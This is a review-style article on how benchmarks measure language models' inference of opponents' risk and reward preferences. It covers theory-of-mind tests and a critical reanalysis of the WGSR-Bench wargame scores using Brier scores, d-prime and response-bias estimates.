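> In this invented example, red can either hold a ridge for a guaranteed 40 points or assault a town, which earns 100 points with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. Both sides know these odds. On turn 12, with the score level, red launches a reckless assault and fails. On turn 18 it has the same choice and assaults again. Is red (A) risk-seeking or (B) risk-averse?

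The word "reckless" lets a model choose A without reading the odds, because "reckless" and "risk-seeking" often appear together in text. *ToMBench* (2024), a theory-of-mind benchmark, calls this kind of success "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

A simple check for the problem is to keep the word "reckless" but raise the chance of success to 0.95. The cautious red from the earlier example then values the assault at 90 points, so it attacks almost as reliably as the gambler, and the attack reveals almost nothing about red's preferences. A model that still confidently answers A is relying on the adjective.

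Repairing the item requires changing the stakes as well as deleting "reckless". At the current stakes a risk-neutral red would usually assault too, which is why two assaults raised the probability of "risk-seeking" to only 0.62 in the earlier calculation with three candidates. If holding earns 60 points instead, the risk-neutral red prefers to hold, and the same two assaults raise the probability to 0.88. The item should also omit the outcome of the first assault.

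> In this repaired version of an invented example, red can hold a ridge for a guaranteed 60 points or assault a town, which earns 100 points with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. Both sides know these odds. Red assaults the town on turn 12 and, given the same choice, again on turn 18. The score is level both times. How probable is it that red is (A) risk-averse, (B) risk-neutral or (C) risk-seeking?

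The item should have a second version in which red holds both times, so that always favouring C doesn't help a model. The order of the options should vary too. Tong and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in different orders, because models sometimes favour a position such as the first answer. Red could still be bluffing in the repaired item, which is a good reason to ask for probabilities.

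### Chance, ceiling and the Brier score

A raw score means little unless it is compared with what guessing would score. The chance level is 50% with two options and 25% with four. If 70% of the players in a test are risk-averse, a model that always answers "risk-averse" scores 70%. Small tests are also noisy. On 100 two-option items, a model that guesses at random often scores between 40% and 60%.

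The highest achievable score may be well below 100%. Suppose half the players in a test are gamblers and half are cautious, and each item shows one decision from the original hill example, where holding is worth 40 points. The gamblers assault 96% of the time and the cautious players 18%. An ideal observer answers "risk-seeking" after every assault and "risk-averse" after every hold. It classifies 96% of the gamblers and 82% of the cautious players correctly, or 89% overall. The other 11% of players made a choice untypical of their type, so no observer could identify them from that decision alone.

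If the players' beliefs about the odds are also unknown, as in the earlier table of four kinds of red, the ceiling falls to 70%. A score of 70% would then be perfect, whereas in the version with known odds it covers only about half the distance from chance to the ceiling:

(70 − 50) / (89 − 50) ≈ 0.51.

The best possible answer can therefore still be wrong about the player. Tsvilodub and colleagues use two separate scores. "Oracle accuracy" is how often a model names the flight the traveller chose, and "Bayes accuracy" is how often it agrees with an ideal assistant that applies Bayes' rule to the earlier rounds. Even the ideal assistant doesn't have perfect oracle accuracy.

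Before training, Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, had a Bayes accuracy close to chance, which is about 33% with three flights to choose from. It reached 69% after training on the travellers' true choices and 84% after training on the ideal assistant's recommendations. Both trained versions made more mistakes in rounds where the ideal assistant was uncertain, as expected of a model that had learned to weigh the evidence.

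This kind of ceiling requires a known rule for how players choose. Nobody has such a rule for human replays, so testers generally compare models with human experts instead. That comparison shows what people can do with the evidence, which may be less than the evidence allows.

Accuracy also ignores confidence. The Brier score takes it into account by squaring the gap between the stated probability *p* and what turns out to be true, then averaging over all items:

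Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if red really is risk-seeking and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better. In the hill example, the right probability after one assault is 0.84. Four models might respond to many such items as follows.

| Stated probability of "risk-seeking" | Accuracy | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% (a coin toss) | 0.250 |
| 0.60 | 84% | 0.192 |
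| 0.84 | 84% | 0.134 |
| 1.00 | 84% | 0.160 |

The last three models choose the same label every time and have the same accuracy. The model whose confidence matches the evidence has a better Brier score than the underconfident and overconfident ones. Even that model scores 0.134 rather than zero, because 16% of the players who assault are cautious.

The same formula works for predictions of the next move. If the opponent is a program, the tester can also compare the forecast with the program's probability of making each move. Xie and colleagues use both methods in their hide-and-seek game. Suppose red assaults with probability 0.7 and a model predicts exactly that. Comparing the probabilities shows no error, but the model's average Brier score is still 0.21 because red's individual moves are partly random.

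### How a false-belief test works

Psychologists developed false-belief stories to find out when children begin to understand that other people can be wrong. A typical one appears in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023). John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. When John comes home, where will he look for the cat?

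John saw the cat go into the basket but didn't see Mark move it, so he still believes it is there. Since he wants the cat, he will look in the basket. The answer follows from who saw what. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that Ullman tested, gave "basket" a probability of 98%.

The reader of this story takes John's desire for granted and has to work out his belief, whereas in the repaired wargame item the odds are public and the reader has to work out what red wants. Rawat and Rust describe a line of research in cognitive science that treats these as two forms of one problem. In "Bayesian theory of mind", an observer assumes that people plan sensibly given their beliefs and desires, then infers both from their actions. In practice, though, the two tests require quite different things of whoever takes them.

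| | False-belief story | Test of risk or reward preference |
|---|---|---|
| What is hidden | A character's belief about one fact | A lasting preference, and often the player's beliefs too |
| Evidence | Who saw or heard what | A few choices, partly random |
| Certainty of the answer | Close to complete if the story is clear | A probability, sometimes near even |
| Knowledge needed | How seeing, hearing and memory work | The game's rules, odds and payoffs, and how choices reflect preferences |
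| The other agent | Usually has no reason to mislead the reader | An opponent who may bluff |

Some theory-of-mind items involve hostile characters. In one from *CogToM*, a businessman who plans to bid for a piece of land invites his rivals to dinner and complains at length about his losses so that they stop taking him seriously. The reader knows from the story that he is preparing to bid, and he is trying to fool only his rivals. In a wargame, the opponent's plans are hidden from the observer, and the opponent may be trying to fool the observer.

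### Small changes to the story

Another researcher, Michal Kosinski, concluded in 2023 that such models could match nine-year-old children, because GPT-3.5 appeared to succeed on stories like the one about the cat. Ullman tested this by making small changes to the stories that alter the right answer. In one version the containers are transparent, so John can see where the cat is when he walks in. GPT-3.5 still gave a 94% probability that he would think the cat was in its original place. It gave 97% in a version where Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat. When Ullman asked where Mark thought the cat was, GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability for the basket, even though Mark had moved the cat out of it himself.

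Some irrelevant changes to the prompt altered the answers. In a related story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", an accidental extra space changed GPT-3.5's answer about whether a character loved eating popcorn or chocolate.

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine correctly answers a hundred small multiplications but fails completely on 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply. He also notes that the mistakes may have come from misunderstanding the scene, such as the difference between "in" and "on", rather than from a failure to reason about minds. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, supports that possibility by reporting that spelling out what a change implies resolves many of the errors. For the transparent box, that would mean stating that John can see the cat.

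Newer models do much better. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles so that models could not have seen them in training. They tested GPT-5, Claude with and without step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3-mini. The models that reasoned step by step answered most of the questions correctly, while Claude without reasoning earned only half the available marks. All five struggled with two variations that made the moved object visible. When the containers were transparent, GPT-5 earned half marks and the others earned none. When the object sat on the containers instead of in them, all five scored zero.

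One of these stories is about Adu, who leaves a flower on a chest. Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude listed these events correctly, called the story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. It apparently recognised the type of puzzle and gave the usual answer. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these two versions are hard because they require the reader to picture the scene. They attribute the general improvement to models finding the right solution more reliably, rather than to a new kind of reasoning about minds.

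Models can also give false-belief answers as probabilities. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes an experiment in which someone moves an object from a blue container to a red one, and the model estimates how likely a character is to look in each. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the blue container, where the character last saw the object. The older GPT-4o gave it only 43% in one condition and about 77% in others. Near-total confidence is appropriate for a story like this, but it would be a mistake when inferring an opponent's preferences from a single assault on a hill.

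*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan actions that lead someone else to hold a particular belief, which is closer to what a player does in a game. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the false-belief tasks, people in 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34%. All three models are from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones.

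### Do theory-of-mind benchmarks cover preferences?

*CogToM* is among the broadest current theory-of-mind benchmarks. It has 8,513 four-option multiple-choice questions in 46 tasks, mostly adapted from psychology. Tong and colleagues tested 22 models, and the best, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80%. GPT-5.1 may have had a slight advantage because it drafted most of the questions before people checked them.

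Scores varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on stories in which a character hides an emotion but only 62% on a simpler task about how people's knowledge depends on what they see. The median model scored about 20%, which is below chance, on questions about what an object or scene looks like from another person's position.

Five of the tasks are about desires. In one, Luna wants hotpot and her twin Lluvia wants steamed fish, and the model has to say where Luna would take the family. In another, a boy, Tom, is thinking about how to spend some money he has found when his aunt offers to pay him for picking apples. The right answer is that he will go to the shop afterwards. Tom puts off his shopping to earn more, but the question is only whether he still wants to shop, not how patient he is.

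The hardest of these tasks for most models was one that psychologists use with toddlers. Ayaka grimaces at a carrot and a cookie, smiles at broccoli and asks for more food. In the story, the model loves cookies and dislikes broccoli, and it has to choose what to hand her. The average score was about 60%, compared with about 95% on stories like Tom's. Llama-2-7B, an early open model, scored below 20%, worse than guessing, which would make sense if it often handed her cookies.

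This matters for tests of risk preference too, since some models show consistent risk attitudes of their own. A cautious model that assumed everyone else was cautious would be right about every cautious opponent. De Haan and colleagues cite two conditions for a valid theory-of-mind test that also apply here: the mental state should differ from the observer's own, and no easier process should be enough to find the answer. A test of risk preference therefore needs both bold and cautious opponents, with separate scores for each.

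None of the desire tasks in *CogToM* requires the model to estimate someone's attitude to risk or delay from a series of choices. The characters mostly state what they want or show it on their faces. Tong and colleagues classify four of eleven earlier benchmarks as also covering some aspect of desire. *ToMBench* covers the same four aspects as *CogToM*, all of which can be tested without gambles: people want different things, one person can want several things, desires affect feelings and actions, and people sometimes act against their desires.

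### Does one skill predict the other?

No study appears to have checked whether the models that do well on a theory-of-mind benchmark also do well on a test of inferring risk or reward preferences. The closest evidence comes from MMToM-QA, a benchmark about a person looking for things in an apartment. Some of its questions are about what the person believes, and others require the model to infer from the person's movements which object they are looking for.

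In results that de Haan and colleagues collected, OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, scored 97.1% on the belief questions but only 44.9% on the goal questions. A model can therefore track beliefs well and still often fail to infer goals from behaviour. However, this is one model on one benchmark, and a goal such as finding a particular object is simpler than a risk preference.

The goal questions were hard for people as well. Gelpí and colleagues report that people answered 74% of them correctly and GPT-4 answered 34%. When the person in the question had changed their beliefs, people scored 65% and GPT-4 scored 2.7%. GPT-4's score was far below chance, so something in these questions must have consistently led it to the wrong answer. The step-by-step Bayesian method raised its score on these questions to 80.4%.

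In the restaurant experiments, Gelpí and colleagues compared language models with an ideal observer. They showed the models ten walks and asked which preferences the diner probably had. When the models answered directly, or after a general instruction to think step by step, their answers did not correlate significantly with the ideal observer's. With the Bayesian method, GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the ideal observer's. This suggests that the models could judge how likely each move was under a given preference but had trouble combining those judgements. However, these are older models, and the study did not include a false-belief test for comparison.

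*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports a similar weakness in the flight task. Without special training, models tended to rely on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. Training on an ideal observer's answers helped, and *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) found that models could apply what they had learned to new domains. False-belief stories hardly test this skill of combining several pieces of weak evidence, because one fact about who saw what is usually enough to answer the question.

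A proper comparison would need to run many models on both kinds of test and control for general ability. Stronger models tend to do better at almost everything, so the two sets of scores could rise together even if reasoning about beliefs didn't help a model judge whether an opponent likes to take risks.

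## What did the wargame benchmark ask, and how did models score?

In June 2025, researchers at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published WGSR-Bench, a set of 1,208 questions about wargames. PsyR-OM-Bench, the part about opponents, contains 420 of the questions.

Many earlier tests of strategic reasoning scored a model mainly by whether it won. Yin and colleagues object that a loss doesn't show which part of the reasoning went wrong. A model that loses a wargame may have misread the map, misjudged its opponent or made a poor plan. They therefore tested skills separately, with 424 questions on understanding the battlefield and 364 on choosing what to do.

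### Where the questions come from

The questions come from MiaoSuan, a platform where people and AI programs play wargames against each other in tournaments and everyday matches. It holds more than 400,000 replays from tens of thousands of people and over 1,000 AI programs. The matches cover 225 scenarios, some with three units a side and others with more than a hundred. The longest match lasted 2,880 steps.

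Yin and colleagues don't say how they chose excerpts from this store, how many of the opponents in the questions were people, or how they determined the correct answers. If experts labelled the excerpts, a high human score partly measures how much people with similar training agree with each other.

### The two tasks

The questions follow a three-level scheme of psychological trait, type of decision and visible behaviour. Yin and colleagues give no sample question, but in an invented example, the trait could be risk-seeking, the type of decision could be attacking with poor information, and the visible behaviour could be a column of tanks crossing open ground without sending scouts ahead.

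In Risk-Reward Attribution, the benchmark's trait attribution task, the model reads part of an opponent's trajectory and judges the opponent's risk preference or reward orientation. Given the tank column and perhaps a few other moves, it should answer "risk-seeking".

Strategic Preference Prediction is action prediction with the opponent's preferences stated in the question. The model picks the most plausible next action from several options. For example, a risk-averse red player might have a damaged tank company near an objective and could storm it, wait for artillery or retreat. Waiting and retreating are both cautious, so the stated preference rules out only the attack, and the model still has to work out which cautious move makes sense in that position.

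Yin and colleagues separated the tasks because they expected them to need different abilities. A model may be able to name a trait using associations it learned from its training text between words like "reckless" or "patient" and kinds of behaviour. They expected predicting an action to be harder for language models, because the model has to consider how the position looks to the opponent, how each option might turn out and which outcome such a player would prefer.

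The separation also makes errors easier to locate. The prediction questions supply the opponent's preferences, so a model that is bad at inferring traits can still do well on them. But no question requires a model to infer a preference and then act on its own inference, as a player in a live game must.

### Who took the test

About 150 people from professional colleges and universities took part in the full benchmark, in three groups by skill. The general group were entry-level strategists with little practical experience, but they knew basic game theory, so they knew more about strategy than most people do. The professionals were experienced players who did consistently well across several kinds of game. The elite group included national-level competitors and military strategy instructors. Yin and colleagues don't say how many people were in each group or how many answered the questions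 about opponents.

Three language models took the same part of the benchmark: R1 and V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Qwen3 from Alibaba. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, but R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers and V3 normally doesn't, so comparing them gives a rough idea of whether step-by-step reasoning helps. Alibaba released Qwen3 in several sizes, and Yin and colleagues don't specify which one they used. They also tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on choosing actions, but report no results for them on modelling opponents.

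DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and R1 and Qwen3 came out in the first four months of 2025. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the scores don't measure what current models can do.

### The scores

The table gives every published score for the opponent-modelling part, out of 100. "Risk-seeking" and "risk-averse" mean what Yin and colleagues call "high risk" and "low risk".

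| | Professional | Elite | General | R1 | Qwen3 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | 85.7 | 85.5 | 77.9 | 49.1 | 47.9 | 45.9 |
| Attribution: risk-seeking | 81.4 | 82.9 | 80.6 | 54.6 | 38.2 | 30.9 |
| Attribution: risk-averse | 89.3 | 84.2 | 84.1 | 43.1 | 47.1 | 50.9 |
| Attribution: long-term | 83.3 | 87.4 | 72.8 | 84.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 |
| Attribution: short-term | 87.8 | 88.3 | 72.0 | 45.2 | 58.1 | 41.9 |
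| Prediction: risk-seeking | 86.3 | 83.0 | 80.0 | 31.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Prediction: risk-averse | 83.8 | 82.7 | 83.5 | 21.9 | 33.2 | 28.3 |
| Prediction: long-term | 89.8 | 85.4 | 84.1 | 60.6 | 61.5 | 60.6 |
| Prediction: short-term | 93.7 | 89.0 | 82.7 | 48.3 | 42.7 | 48.3 |

The overall scores differ from the plain averages of the eight category scores, probably because the categories contain different numbers of questions. For example, the general group's category scores average 80.0, but its overall score is 77.9.

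The weakest human group scored almost 29 points higher than the best model. The three models scored within 3.2 points of each other. With 420 questions, a score near 50 has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the order of the models may be due to chance.

R1's results on reward orientation are the most uneven. It scored 84.0 at recognising opponents who play for long-term gains, slightly above the professionals and 11 points above the general group. On opponents who play for quick gains it scored only 45.2, while the professionals scored 87.8. If the 420 questions are spread evenly, each category has about 50, and the gap of nearly 39 points between R1's two scores is far too large to be chance. V3 shows the same pattern and also beat the general group at recognising opponents who play for long-term gains. Yin and colleagues' claim that people outperformed the models on all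 dimensions is therefore a little too strong.

The models did worst at predicting what risk-seeking and risk-averse opponents would do. They scored between 21.9 and 35.2, even though the questions included the opponent's risk preference. All three human groups scored at least 80 on the same questions. Yin and colleagues say the models scored better than random guessing overall, but they don't give the score for guessing or the number of answer options.

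Step-by-step reasoning made little difference except in one category. R1 scored almost 24 points higher than V3 at recognising risk-seeking opponents, but about 8 points lower at recognising risk-averse ones. When predicting actions, R1 did no better than V3 in three of the four categories and only 0.4 points better in the other. The two models have identical scores for predicting long-term players (60.6) and short-term players (48.3). This might be because they share a base model, or because the published table contains a copying error.

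### How the researchers explain the results

Yin and colleagues offer several explanations for the models' weaknesses but ran no experiments to test them. Some of these hypotheses fit the scores better than others.

One possible explanation is that models favour long-term plans. Much of the text they learn from may describe sensible long-term planning, which would make long-term players easier for them to recognise and predict. The scores fit this well, because all three models did better on long-term than on short-term opponents in both tasks. Yin and colleagues add that short-term play can be harder to interpret, since it is often a reaction to a passing opportunity rather than part of a coherent plan. But their human participants had no such trouble, and the two more skilled groups did slightly better on short-term players in both tasks. A model that answers "long-term" too often would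 also produce a similar pattern in the attribution scores, whatever its training text contained.

They also suggest that training text contains mostly cautious, conventional behaviour, which leaves models poorly prepared for aggressive opponents. The evidence for this is mixed. Qwen3 and V3 recognised risk-averse opponents more often than risk-seeking ones, but R1 did the opposite. In the prediction task, all three models did slightly better on risk-seeking opponents, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

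Another proposal is that models struggle to tell a risk-seeking player from one acting at random, especially when the excerpt is short. This is plausible, because a few odd moves can come from either. But it would also make the task hard for people, and even the general group scored 80.6 at recognising risk-seekers. Either the excerpts contained enough evidence to separate the two, or people found some other cue in the questions.

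The most ambitious explanation is that language models are weak at forward simulation, meaning that they can't easily imagine how a particular kind of player would act in a new situation. As evidence, Yin and colleagues note that the models did worse at prediction than at attribution. R1's average over the four categories falls from 56.7 on attribution to 40.5 on prediction, and the other two models' averages also fall. By contrast, the professionals' average rises from 85.5 to 88.4 and the general group's from 77.4 to 82.6, while the elite group's barely changes.

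The same drop could have simpler causes. If the prediction questions had more answer options than the attribution questions, a model that often guessed would score lower on them without being any worse at the task. The models may also have misunderstood the position on the board, and a model that can't tell which side is winning will have trouble predicting what a cautious commander would do next, however well it understands caution. In the battlefield part of the benchmark, people averaged 79.9 and the best model 58.2. On questions that required an assessment of a complex situation, people scored 85.9 and the best model 37.5. Those questions involved images and went to different models, so the figures don't apply directly to R1, V3 and Qwen3.

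Vague wording may also have lowered the scores on risk questions. Yin and colleagues report that accuracy fell on risk questions with vague phrases such as "moderately high risk". In their results, the models scored 39.5 on risk-based questions and 59.7 on reward-based ones, which they considered more clearly worded. If vague phrases caused much of the difference, the low scores on risk questions partly reflect how the models understood the wording.

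The discussion also makes two claims that the results don't support. Yin and colleagues conclude that models fail to use the traits they infer when making predictions, but the test can't show this because the prediction questions supply the traits. They also write that the models differed from each other more in prediction than in attribution, but in their table the gap between the best and worst model is wider in attribution for three of the four categories. The attribution gap reaches almost 24 points for risk-seeking opponents, while the prediction gap never exceeds about 11 points.

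They credit the general group's strong results to people's intuitive grasp of social behaviour. The planning part of the benchmark, which tested choosing what to do, offers some support. The average human participants scored only 45.0 on it, behind OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 60.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 at 56.9 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL at 51.1. People without much training may therefore compare better with models at judging opponents than at planning. The comparison is loose, since the two parts used different models and scoring methods. A version of Qwen 2.5 VL also graded the planning answers, which could have favoured the Qwen model being tested.

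### Work since the benchmark

As of December 2026, PsyR-OM-Bench has no known published results for newer models, no public release of its questions and no direct successor. Other researchers therefore can't check the answer key or test whether current models have closed the gap. Yin and colleagues said they would add more scenarios and kinds of opponent.

They also planned to combine the three skills in a program that plays the wargame itself. An early version, which used a language model from the Chinese company Zhipu to choose its strategy, won an average of about 41% of its matches across 16 scenarios. It did not yet include the component for assessing the opponent, so its results can't show whether better opponent modelling would have won more games.

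Later work on military AI has mostly treated the benchmark as background. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. It criticises WGSR-Bench for leaving out the laws of war and for relying on games instead of real conflicts, but it did not run any models on WGSR-Bench. Its test grades a model's choice of targets, use of resources, timing and protection of its forces. A model could do well on all of these without identifying the enemy commander's attitude to risk.

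The closest follow-up is *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a method for building opponent models. Five of its six authors also worked on WGSR-Bench. Like WGSR-Bench, *SOM* separates working out how an opponent decides from predicting its next move, but here the language model has to use its own account of the opponent to make the prediction. In one of the games, players choose a number from 1 to 100, and whoever comes closest to 80% of the average wins. After each round, GPT-4o suggests why the opponent chose its number, for example because it was adjusting to its rival's last move. The program keeps the explanations that recur most often and has GPT-4o reason through them to predict the opponent's next number.

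This approach won 53% of games on average, compared with 45% for the best other prompting method. Cao and colleagues also added the components one at a time. With only direct links between what GPT-4o observed and what the opponent did, it won 19% of games. Adding the intermediate explanations raised this to 51%, although the average prediction error fell only from 30.4% to 27.1%. The opponents were other language-model players, and Cao and colleagues did not ask GPT-4o to identify the opponents' risk or reward preferences. They acknowledge that the explanations are patterns inferred from play and may not match how an opponent actually decides.

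## Do the wargame scores measure inference or a lean toward certain answers?

R1 recognised 84.0% of the opponents who played for long-term gains but only 45.2% of those who played for quick ones. It may be better at recognising long-term play, or it may favour the answer "long-term". Favouring that answer would produce the same pattern, because the model would be right about most long-term players and wrong about many of the others. Psychologists call this response bias, a tendency to give one answer more often than another whatever the evidence.

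The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how much of each model's score comes from skill and how much from bias. Yin and colleagues did not estimate this, so the calculations below are new. They use only the numbers in the paper's table.

### Separating skill from lean

R1 was right about 84.0% of the long-term players and 45.2% of the short-term players. If the reward questions offered only two answers, "long-term" and "short-term", R1 answered "long-term" for 54.8% of the short-term players. Its average accuracy over the two groups is 64.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

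A measure called d′ ("d-prime") shows how well an observer separates two groups, apart from any liking for one answer. Imagine that each excerpt leaves the observer with an impression of how patient the player is. The impressions are stronger on average for long-term players, but the two groups overlap. The observer answers "long-term" whenever the impression passes some threshold. A low threshold produces many "long-term" answers for both groups, right and wrong. d′ is the distance between the two groups' average impressions, in standard deviations, and it stays the same wherever the threshold lies:

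d′ = z(share of long-term players called long-term) − z(share of short-term players called long-term).

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For R1 the result is 0.99 − 0.12 = 0.87. An observer with a d′ of 0 can't tell the groups apart. With a neutral threshold, a d′ of 1 gives about 69% accuracy and a d′ of 2 about 84%.

| | Long-term players called "long-term" | Short-term players called "long-term" | Average accuracy | d′ |
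|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 84.0% | 54.8% | 64.6% | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 | 68.0% | 41.9% | 63.1% | 0.67 |
| V3 | 80.0% | 58.1% | 61.0% | 0.64 |
| General group | 72.8% | 28.0% | 72.4% | 1.19 |
| Professionals | 83.3% | 12.2% | 85.6% | 2.13 |
| Elite group | 87.4% | 11.7% | 87.9% | 2.34 |

R1 and V3 lean clearly towards "long-term". Qwen3 hardly leans either way, yet its average accuracy is almost the same as R1's. The lean accounts for most of the 39-point gap between R1's two scores, but R1 still has some ability to separate the groups. With a neutral threshold, it would get about 67% of each group right.

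R1's apparent win over the general group at spotting long-term players also disappears, because R1 called short-term players "long-term" about twice as often as those people did. On the other hand, R1's average accuracy is only 8 points below theirs, whereas its overall score on the benchmark is almost 29 points lower. (The human figures are rough, since they pool people who may lean in different directions.)

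All of this assumes there were only two possible answers. Yin and colleagues describe the choice as short-term versus long-term, which suggests two, but they never give the number. If there were more, some of R1's wrong answers about short-term players may have been something other than "long-term", and the calculation would overstate its lean toward that answer.

### The risk scores and the missing chance level

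The same uncertainty about the number of options matters more for risk. Averaged over risk-seeking and risk-averse opponents, R1 scored 48.9, Qwen3 42.7 and V3 40.9. All three scores are below the 50 expected from guessing if the models had two options, but well above the 25 expected if they had four.

On the two-option reading, R1 answered "risk-seeking" for 54.6% of the risk-seeking opponents and 56.9% of the risk-averse ones, so its answers didn't distinguish the two groups. V3 gave that answer less often for the risk-seeking opponents (30.9%) than for the risk-averse ones (49.1%), the reverse of what correct inference would produce. Chance could produce a gap of that size, but so could a consistent misunderstanding of what counts as risky in the game.

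The paper doesn't make clear whether the questions about risk had two possible answers or more. Yin and colleagues write that models often inferred risk traits at "near-random levels", which fits scores in the forties only if there were two options. But a question with the phrase "moderately high risk" might have offered a graded scale with three or more answers.

The prediction questions probably had more than two options. R1 scored 21.9 at predicting risk-averse opponents, and with only two actions to choose from, a model would have to be wrong very consistently to score that low. If there were four options, the models' scores on the risk-based prediction questions (21.9 to 35.2) are close to chance, while their scores of about 61 for long-term players are far above it. If the attribution questions had only two options, the models scored lower on prediction partly because a guess is less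 likely to be right.

### Small groups and odd numbers

The reward-attribution scores suggest how many questions each group contained. R1's 84.0%, V3's 80.0% and Qwen3's 68.0% are exactly 21, 20 and 17 out of 25. On short-term players, their scores match 14, 13 and 18 out of 31. Multiples such as 50 and 62 also fit, so the group sizes are an inference, but all three models' scores are unlikely to fit the same small denominator in both groups by chance.

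If the groups really held 25 and 31 questions, the scores are imprecise. R1's 84.0% is compatible with a true rate from about 65% to 94%. Its average accuracy of 64.6% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so R1 probably did better than guessing, though perhaps not by much. Qwen3's result is only just distinguishable from guessing, and V3's isn't. The scores are too imprecise to rank the three models. The evidence that R1 leans toward "long-term" is stronger, because it would have given that answer 38 times out of 56 when only 25 of the players were long-term.

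The risk-attribution scores nearly match what groups of 55 and 51 would produce, with a mismatch of 0.1 points in each. If the groups are that size, the two-category averages have margins of error of 9 or 10 points, so none of the three models is clearly below 50.

The risk-prediction scores are harder to explain. On risk-seeking opponents, R1 scored 31.1 and V3 30.7. For two scores to differ by so little, one question must be worth no more than half a point (allowing for rounding), so the group must have at least 200 questions. Qwen3's 33.2 on risk-averse opponents requires at least 184, the smallest number of questions that can give a score that rounds to 33.2 (61 out of 184). Together with the 25 and 31 from reward attribution, that makes at least 440 questions, but the whole set has 420.

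These scores therefore can't all be simple percentages of questions answered correctly. Yin and colleagues may have averaged several runs, given partial credit or made an error in the table. Averaging would be harmless, but the groups could then be smaller than the fractions suggest. Running the same 25 questions many times shows how consistently a model answers them, but adds little evidence about how it would do on others.

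Other details in the paper don't agree with each other:

- R1 and V3 have identical scores in two prediction categories. Two unrelated models of equal ability would tie on a given group of 50 questions about 8% of the time, and on both of two such groups less than 1% of the time. Their shared base model makes ties likelier, however.
- The text gives R1 a "risk recognition score" of 55.8, which appears nowhere in the table.
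- It also puts the models below 40 at recognising risk-seeking opponents, although R1 scored 54.6.
- The claim that models differed more in prediction than in attribution, which the table contradicts, comes with an example in which R1 and Qwen3 are "over 12 points" apart. Their widest gap in prediction is 11.3.

None of these slips changes the main finding that people scored much higher, but they make it unwise to base an explanation on differences of a few points. Without a sample question or the raw answers, nobody outside the project can correct the slips.

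### Are the labels right?

The scores depend on the labels being accurate, but Yin and colleagues don't explain how they decided that a player was risk-seeking or short-term, or say whether different labellers agreed. The professionals scored about 85% overall. They could have got that score by judging every player correctly if 15% of the labels were wrong at random, or by making mistakes 15% of the time if all the labels were right.

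On a two-option question, random labelling errors would only pull scores towards 50, but a systematic error could push a model below it. If the labellers simply counted attacks, for instance, a model that took the game score into account would lose marks for its better reasoning. There is no sign that R1, Qwen3 or V3 reasoned this way, but the published scores can't rule it out.

The human results count in the benchmark's favour. All three groups scored at least 72 in every category, so the questions contained information people could use, and the answers weren't arbitrary. Experience also helped where one would expect. The professionals beat the general group by about 13 points on average at judging reward orientation, but by only about 3 on risk attribution, perhaps because novices can see boldness more easily than patience.

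People may have relied on a convention they shared with the labellers, for instance that a player who sends a tank column without scouts is a gambler. Someone who knows wargames would recognise this convention at once. Learning it is a real skill, but it isn't the same as working out what a player wants. People seem less likely to have relied on a giveaway such as the word "reckless" in the question, since language models are very good at picking up such associations and would have used them too.

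Unfamiliar rules may explain more of the gap than any weakness in reading opponents. The platform's standard scenarios offer 300 to 500 possible actions at each decision, and larger battles offer up to 3,000. To recognise a risky move, an observer has to know roughly what the weapons can do and what the player could have done instead. It may be easier to tell from the order of a player's moves whether it is preparing something for later. This would explain why the models do better on reward than on risk, even if they understand both traits equally well.

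People may also have had help with the rules. In the planning part of the benchmark, participants watched slide presentations about each scenario and played several rounds before their final analysis. Yin and colleagues don't say what participants saw before the questions about opponents, or whether the models received the same material. A control question asking which of two moves is riskier would have been easy to add. If a model can't answer that, its failure to identify a risk-seeking player reveals little about opponent modelling.

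### Do people project their own preferences?

A lean towards one answer can come from the observer's own character. People who are cautious or patient may expect others to be the same. Psychologists call this the false-consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how much other people resemble oneself.

The hill example shows how projection would affect a sensible observer. After one assault, an observer who started with even odds is 84% sure that red is risk-seeking. A more cautious observer who started at 20% reaches only 57%, and needs a second assault to pass 85%. Projection therefore matters most when the record is short.

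Devaine and Daunizeau (2017), in *Learning about and from others' prudence, impatience or laziness*, tested this on 56 people, who first made 40 choices about each of three costs. For delay, they chose between a small payment in three days and a larger one up to a year later. For risk, they chose between a 90% chance of a small prize and a lower chance of a bigger one. For effort, they had to squeeze a grip device harder to earn more.

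Participants then guessed the choices of a supposed earlier participant, actually a computer program, and saw the program's choice after each guess. The program shared the participant's attitude to one of the three costs and had a clearly different attitude to another. In the first five guesses, participants did much better when the program's attitude matched theirs, but by the last five this difference had gone.

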